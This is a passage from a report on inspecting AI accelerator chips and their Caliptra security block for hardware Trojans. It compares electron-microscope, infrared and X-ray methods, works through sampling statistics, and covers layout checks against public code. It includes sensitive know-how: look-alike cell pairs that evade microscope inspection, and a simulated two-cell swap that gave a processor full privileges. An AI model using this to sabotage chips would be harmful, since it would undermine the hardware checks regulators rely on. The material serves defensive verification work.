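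The newer method uses vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. It builds a reference pattern for each cell type from 50 examples, which removes most of the image noise. The similarity of two patterns is the share of their vias that match, so identical patterns score 1 and patterns in which 12 of 16 vias match score 0.75.

Despite the perfect result, the method might still miss some replacements. A knowledgeable attacker would choose replacements that resemble the original cells, which the 2023 team had not done. Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns in the 28-nanometre library, one pair each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries, and none in the 65-nanometre library.

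Cells of the same width looked more alike in the 28-nanometre library, where their average similarity was 0.5, than in the older libraries, where it was 0.35 to 0.37. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on smaller processes, though they base this on a single 28-nanometre library. A better microscope alone won't solve it. Images that reveal doping might distinguish some of the pairs, but producing them across a whole chip would be expensive.

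To show what look-alike cells make possible, researchers altered layouts of Ibex, the processor design that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor run all software with full privileges. They tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the chips. The sabotage was always active, so a program that tried to read protected memory would expose it. Microscope inspection and testing therefore work best together, although a Trojan with a rare trigger could still go undetected in the tests.

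Before manufacture, the integrator can deal with look-alikes by telling its layout software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding these cells from the 28-nanometre Ibex design increased area by only 0.013% and power use by 0.022%, and changed timing by 0.047%. A regulator could reasonably ask for a similar analysis of look-alikes in the cell library used for any accelerator it planned to endorse.

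The analysis also takes little computing power. For a 28-nanometre chip, it took about 25 to 27 hours on a laptop, including two to four hours of human review. That excludes preparing and photographing the chip, which requires expensive equipment and many hours of skilled work.

### Methods that leave the chip intact

Silicon is nearly transparent to some infrared light, so a camera can photograph a chip through its back without damaging it. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, did this with lightly modified consumer cameras and exposures of several seconds. The chip can stay on its circuit board if its package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. On an accelerator, an inspector would first have to remove at least the cooling equipment.

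Each pixel in Huang's images covers about 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres, and a logic gate on a 28-nanometre process is only about 0.8 micrometres tall. The images therefore show memories and other large blocks but not individual gates. Even on a process below 10 nanometres, Huang expects to determine a memory's size to within a few rows or columns.

Caliptra's logic is much finer than that. A block of a quarter of a square millimetre would cover roughly 200,000 pixels in Huang's sharpest image. The complete subsystem has about 1.6 million gates, so several gates would share each pixel. An inspector might notice a large unexplained circuit, but not one or two altered gates.

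Infrared inspection could still make a chip's self-tests more trustworthy. A Trojan might detect a self-test and supply the expected answers. Huang suggests designing the test so that faking those answers takes enough extra circuitry to be visible in infrared. A rough calculation suggests this is feasible at 28 nanometres, but smaller processes would need more elaborate tests. Huang also lists doping changes as invisible to electron microscopes, but Sugawara and colleagues had already shown that these microscopes can reveal them in suitably prepared chips.

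X-rays can show much more detail. In ptychography, a narrow beam scans a sample in overlapping steps, and a computer reconstructs an image from how the X-rays scatter. In 2024 a team led from a Swiss research centre reported a resolution of 4 nanometres, a record according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*.

The sample was less than 5 micrometres in diameter. According to eeNews Europe's *4nm 3d chip x ray sets world record*, the researchers cut it out of a commercial AMD processor with a focused ion beam. Preparing the sample destroyed the chip, although X-ray imaging itself doesn't have to. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that collecting the data took about 40 hours and that a brighter X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour.

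At that sample size, Caliptra's quarter of a square millimetre would make at least 12,700 samples:

- One sample covers at most π × 2.5² ≈ 19.6 square micrometres.
- The block covers 250,000 square micrometres, and 250,000 / 19.6 ≈ 12,700.
- At 40 hours each, the scans would take about 58 years of continuous beam time.
- At one hour each, they would take about 17 months.

These figures leave out the time to cut and mount the samples. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They hope to speed up the scans by using the regular, layered structure of chips, and they cite the ability to image intact chips as an advantage of X-rays over electron microscopes. An inspector could also save time by scanning only the most sensitive parts of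 Caliptra, such as the key vault, but would need the layout to find them.

The beam comes from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building, and few exist in the world. Huang warns that sending a chip to one creates a new risk, because someone could tamper with the chip or replace it on the way back.

Smaller X-ray machines are improving too. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory machine that can image features as small as 160 nanometres inside a chip. The new detector is faster than an earlier one, which took about 240 hours to scan the same region, but the machine's resolution is still too coarse to check individual transistors made on a leading-edge process.

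| Method | Detail shown | Does the chip survive? | Main obstacle for a block inside a leading accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | Individual cells, in the 28 nm study | No | Look-alike cells, and no comparable public results on leading processes |
| Infrared | 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres per pixel | Yes | Several gates share each pixel |
| X-ray ptychography | 4 nanometres | Not in the record experiment | Small samples and scarce beam time |
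| Laboratory X-ray machine | Features of 160 nanometres | Depends on how the sample is prepared | Too coarse for the transistors |

### How many accelerators to destroy

Since the most practical detailed inspection destroys the chip, an inspector can only examine samples and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose someone has altered a share p of the chips, and inspection catches an altered chip with probability d. A randomly chosen chip then reveals the problem with probability pd. The chance that n samples reveal it at least once is:

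1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

This assumes a large batch and independent results for each sample.

| Share altered (p) | Chance of catching an altered chip (d) | 1 sample | 10 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 26% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 78% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

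If one chip in a hundred is altered, an inspector who catches every alteration would still have to examine about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding one, or about 3,000 if one in a thousand is altered. Inspection destroys the chips, and few buyers would agree to lose that many accelerators.

Altered masks put the same change into every chip, so inspecting one chip is enough if the inspection method can recognise the change. But if the attacker swapped two cells that look identical under the microscope, d is zero, and destroying 300 chips to inspect them would reveal no more than destroying one.

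The 50% row for altered masks is also optimistic. A second sample may reveal a change that image noise hid in the first, but every chip contains the same pair of similar cells, so an inspector who misses the change once is likely to miss it again. After a few samples, better imaging or a cell library without look-alikes would help more than destroying another accelerator.

Sampling, like random on-site inspections, works badly against an attacker who targets a single machine. Even if the inspector destroyed 300 of an operator's 1,000 accelerators, there would be a 70% chance that the altered one was among the 700 left.

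The inspector should also choose the samples itself, after delivery, because a vendor that supplied them could pick clean chips. A result applies only to chips made from the same masks, so the inspector needs new samples whenever the fab revises the masks, and would have to rely on the vendor or the fab to report the revision. Infrared inspection could help here, and Huang suggests building a database of images to detect unannounced changes to a chip. Because the method doesn't damage the chip, an inspector could use it on every accelerator and keep the electron microscope for a few.

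### What public code adds to an inspection

Huang argues that inspection works best with open designs because the inspector knows what should be there. If Caliptra's public code calls for a memory of a certain size, an inspector can look for that memory and ask about any others. With a closed root of trust, an outsider has no public design to check the chip against.

For a gate-by-gate inspection, the public RTL is only half of the reference. The inspector has to make two comparisons:

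1. **The layout against the public RTL.** Chip designers already use software to check that a netlist does what its RTL describes and that a layout matches its netlist. With the necessary files, an inspector could run these checks on the Caliptra block.
2. **The finished chip against the layout.** This is what the electron-microscope studies tested.

Skipping the first comparison would let the integrator cheat. Dorschel and colleagues and Trippel and colleagues all assume that the integrator is honest and that the danger begins at the fab. If the integrator had put a Trojan in the layout, the finished chip would still match that layout. A regulator that distrusts the vendor therefore can't simply accept the vendor's layout as the reference.

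A practical arrangement might let the inspector examine the layout on the integrator's premises and keep only a hash of the file. When the accelerators arrived, the inspector could return with images of a sampled chip, use the hash to confirm that the integrator was presenting the same file, and compare the images with the layout. The integrator wouldn't have to publish anything, but the inspector would still need tools and computers that the integrator didn't control.

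Caliptra's boot code is perhaps the best target for this kind of inspection, since attestation doesn't cover it. Someone who photographed the read-only memory that holds it in enough detail could recover the stored bits and compare them with the published code. They would need to know how the supplier arranges the bits, and the work would be harder if the memory stored them in its doping.

Parts without public source remain a problem. An inspector could confirm that the noise source matched the integrator's layout but would have no open design to judge it by. Even if the inspector could read the fuses of a destroyed chip, the inspector would learn only that chip's stored value, not who else knew it.

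All of this is easier with a separate security chip than with a block inside an accelerator. A separate chip doesn't need a leading-edge manufacturing process, so its maker could choose an older one with few look-alike cells and structures large enough for existing microscopes. Its whole layout would be small and contain no accelerator trade secrets. A regulator that wanted 300 samples could destroy 300 inexpensive chips, although the result wouldn't apply to the accelerator beside the security chip.
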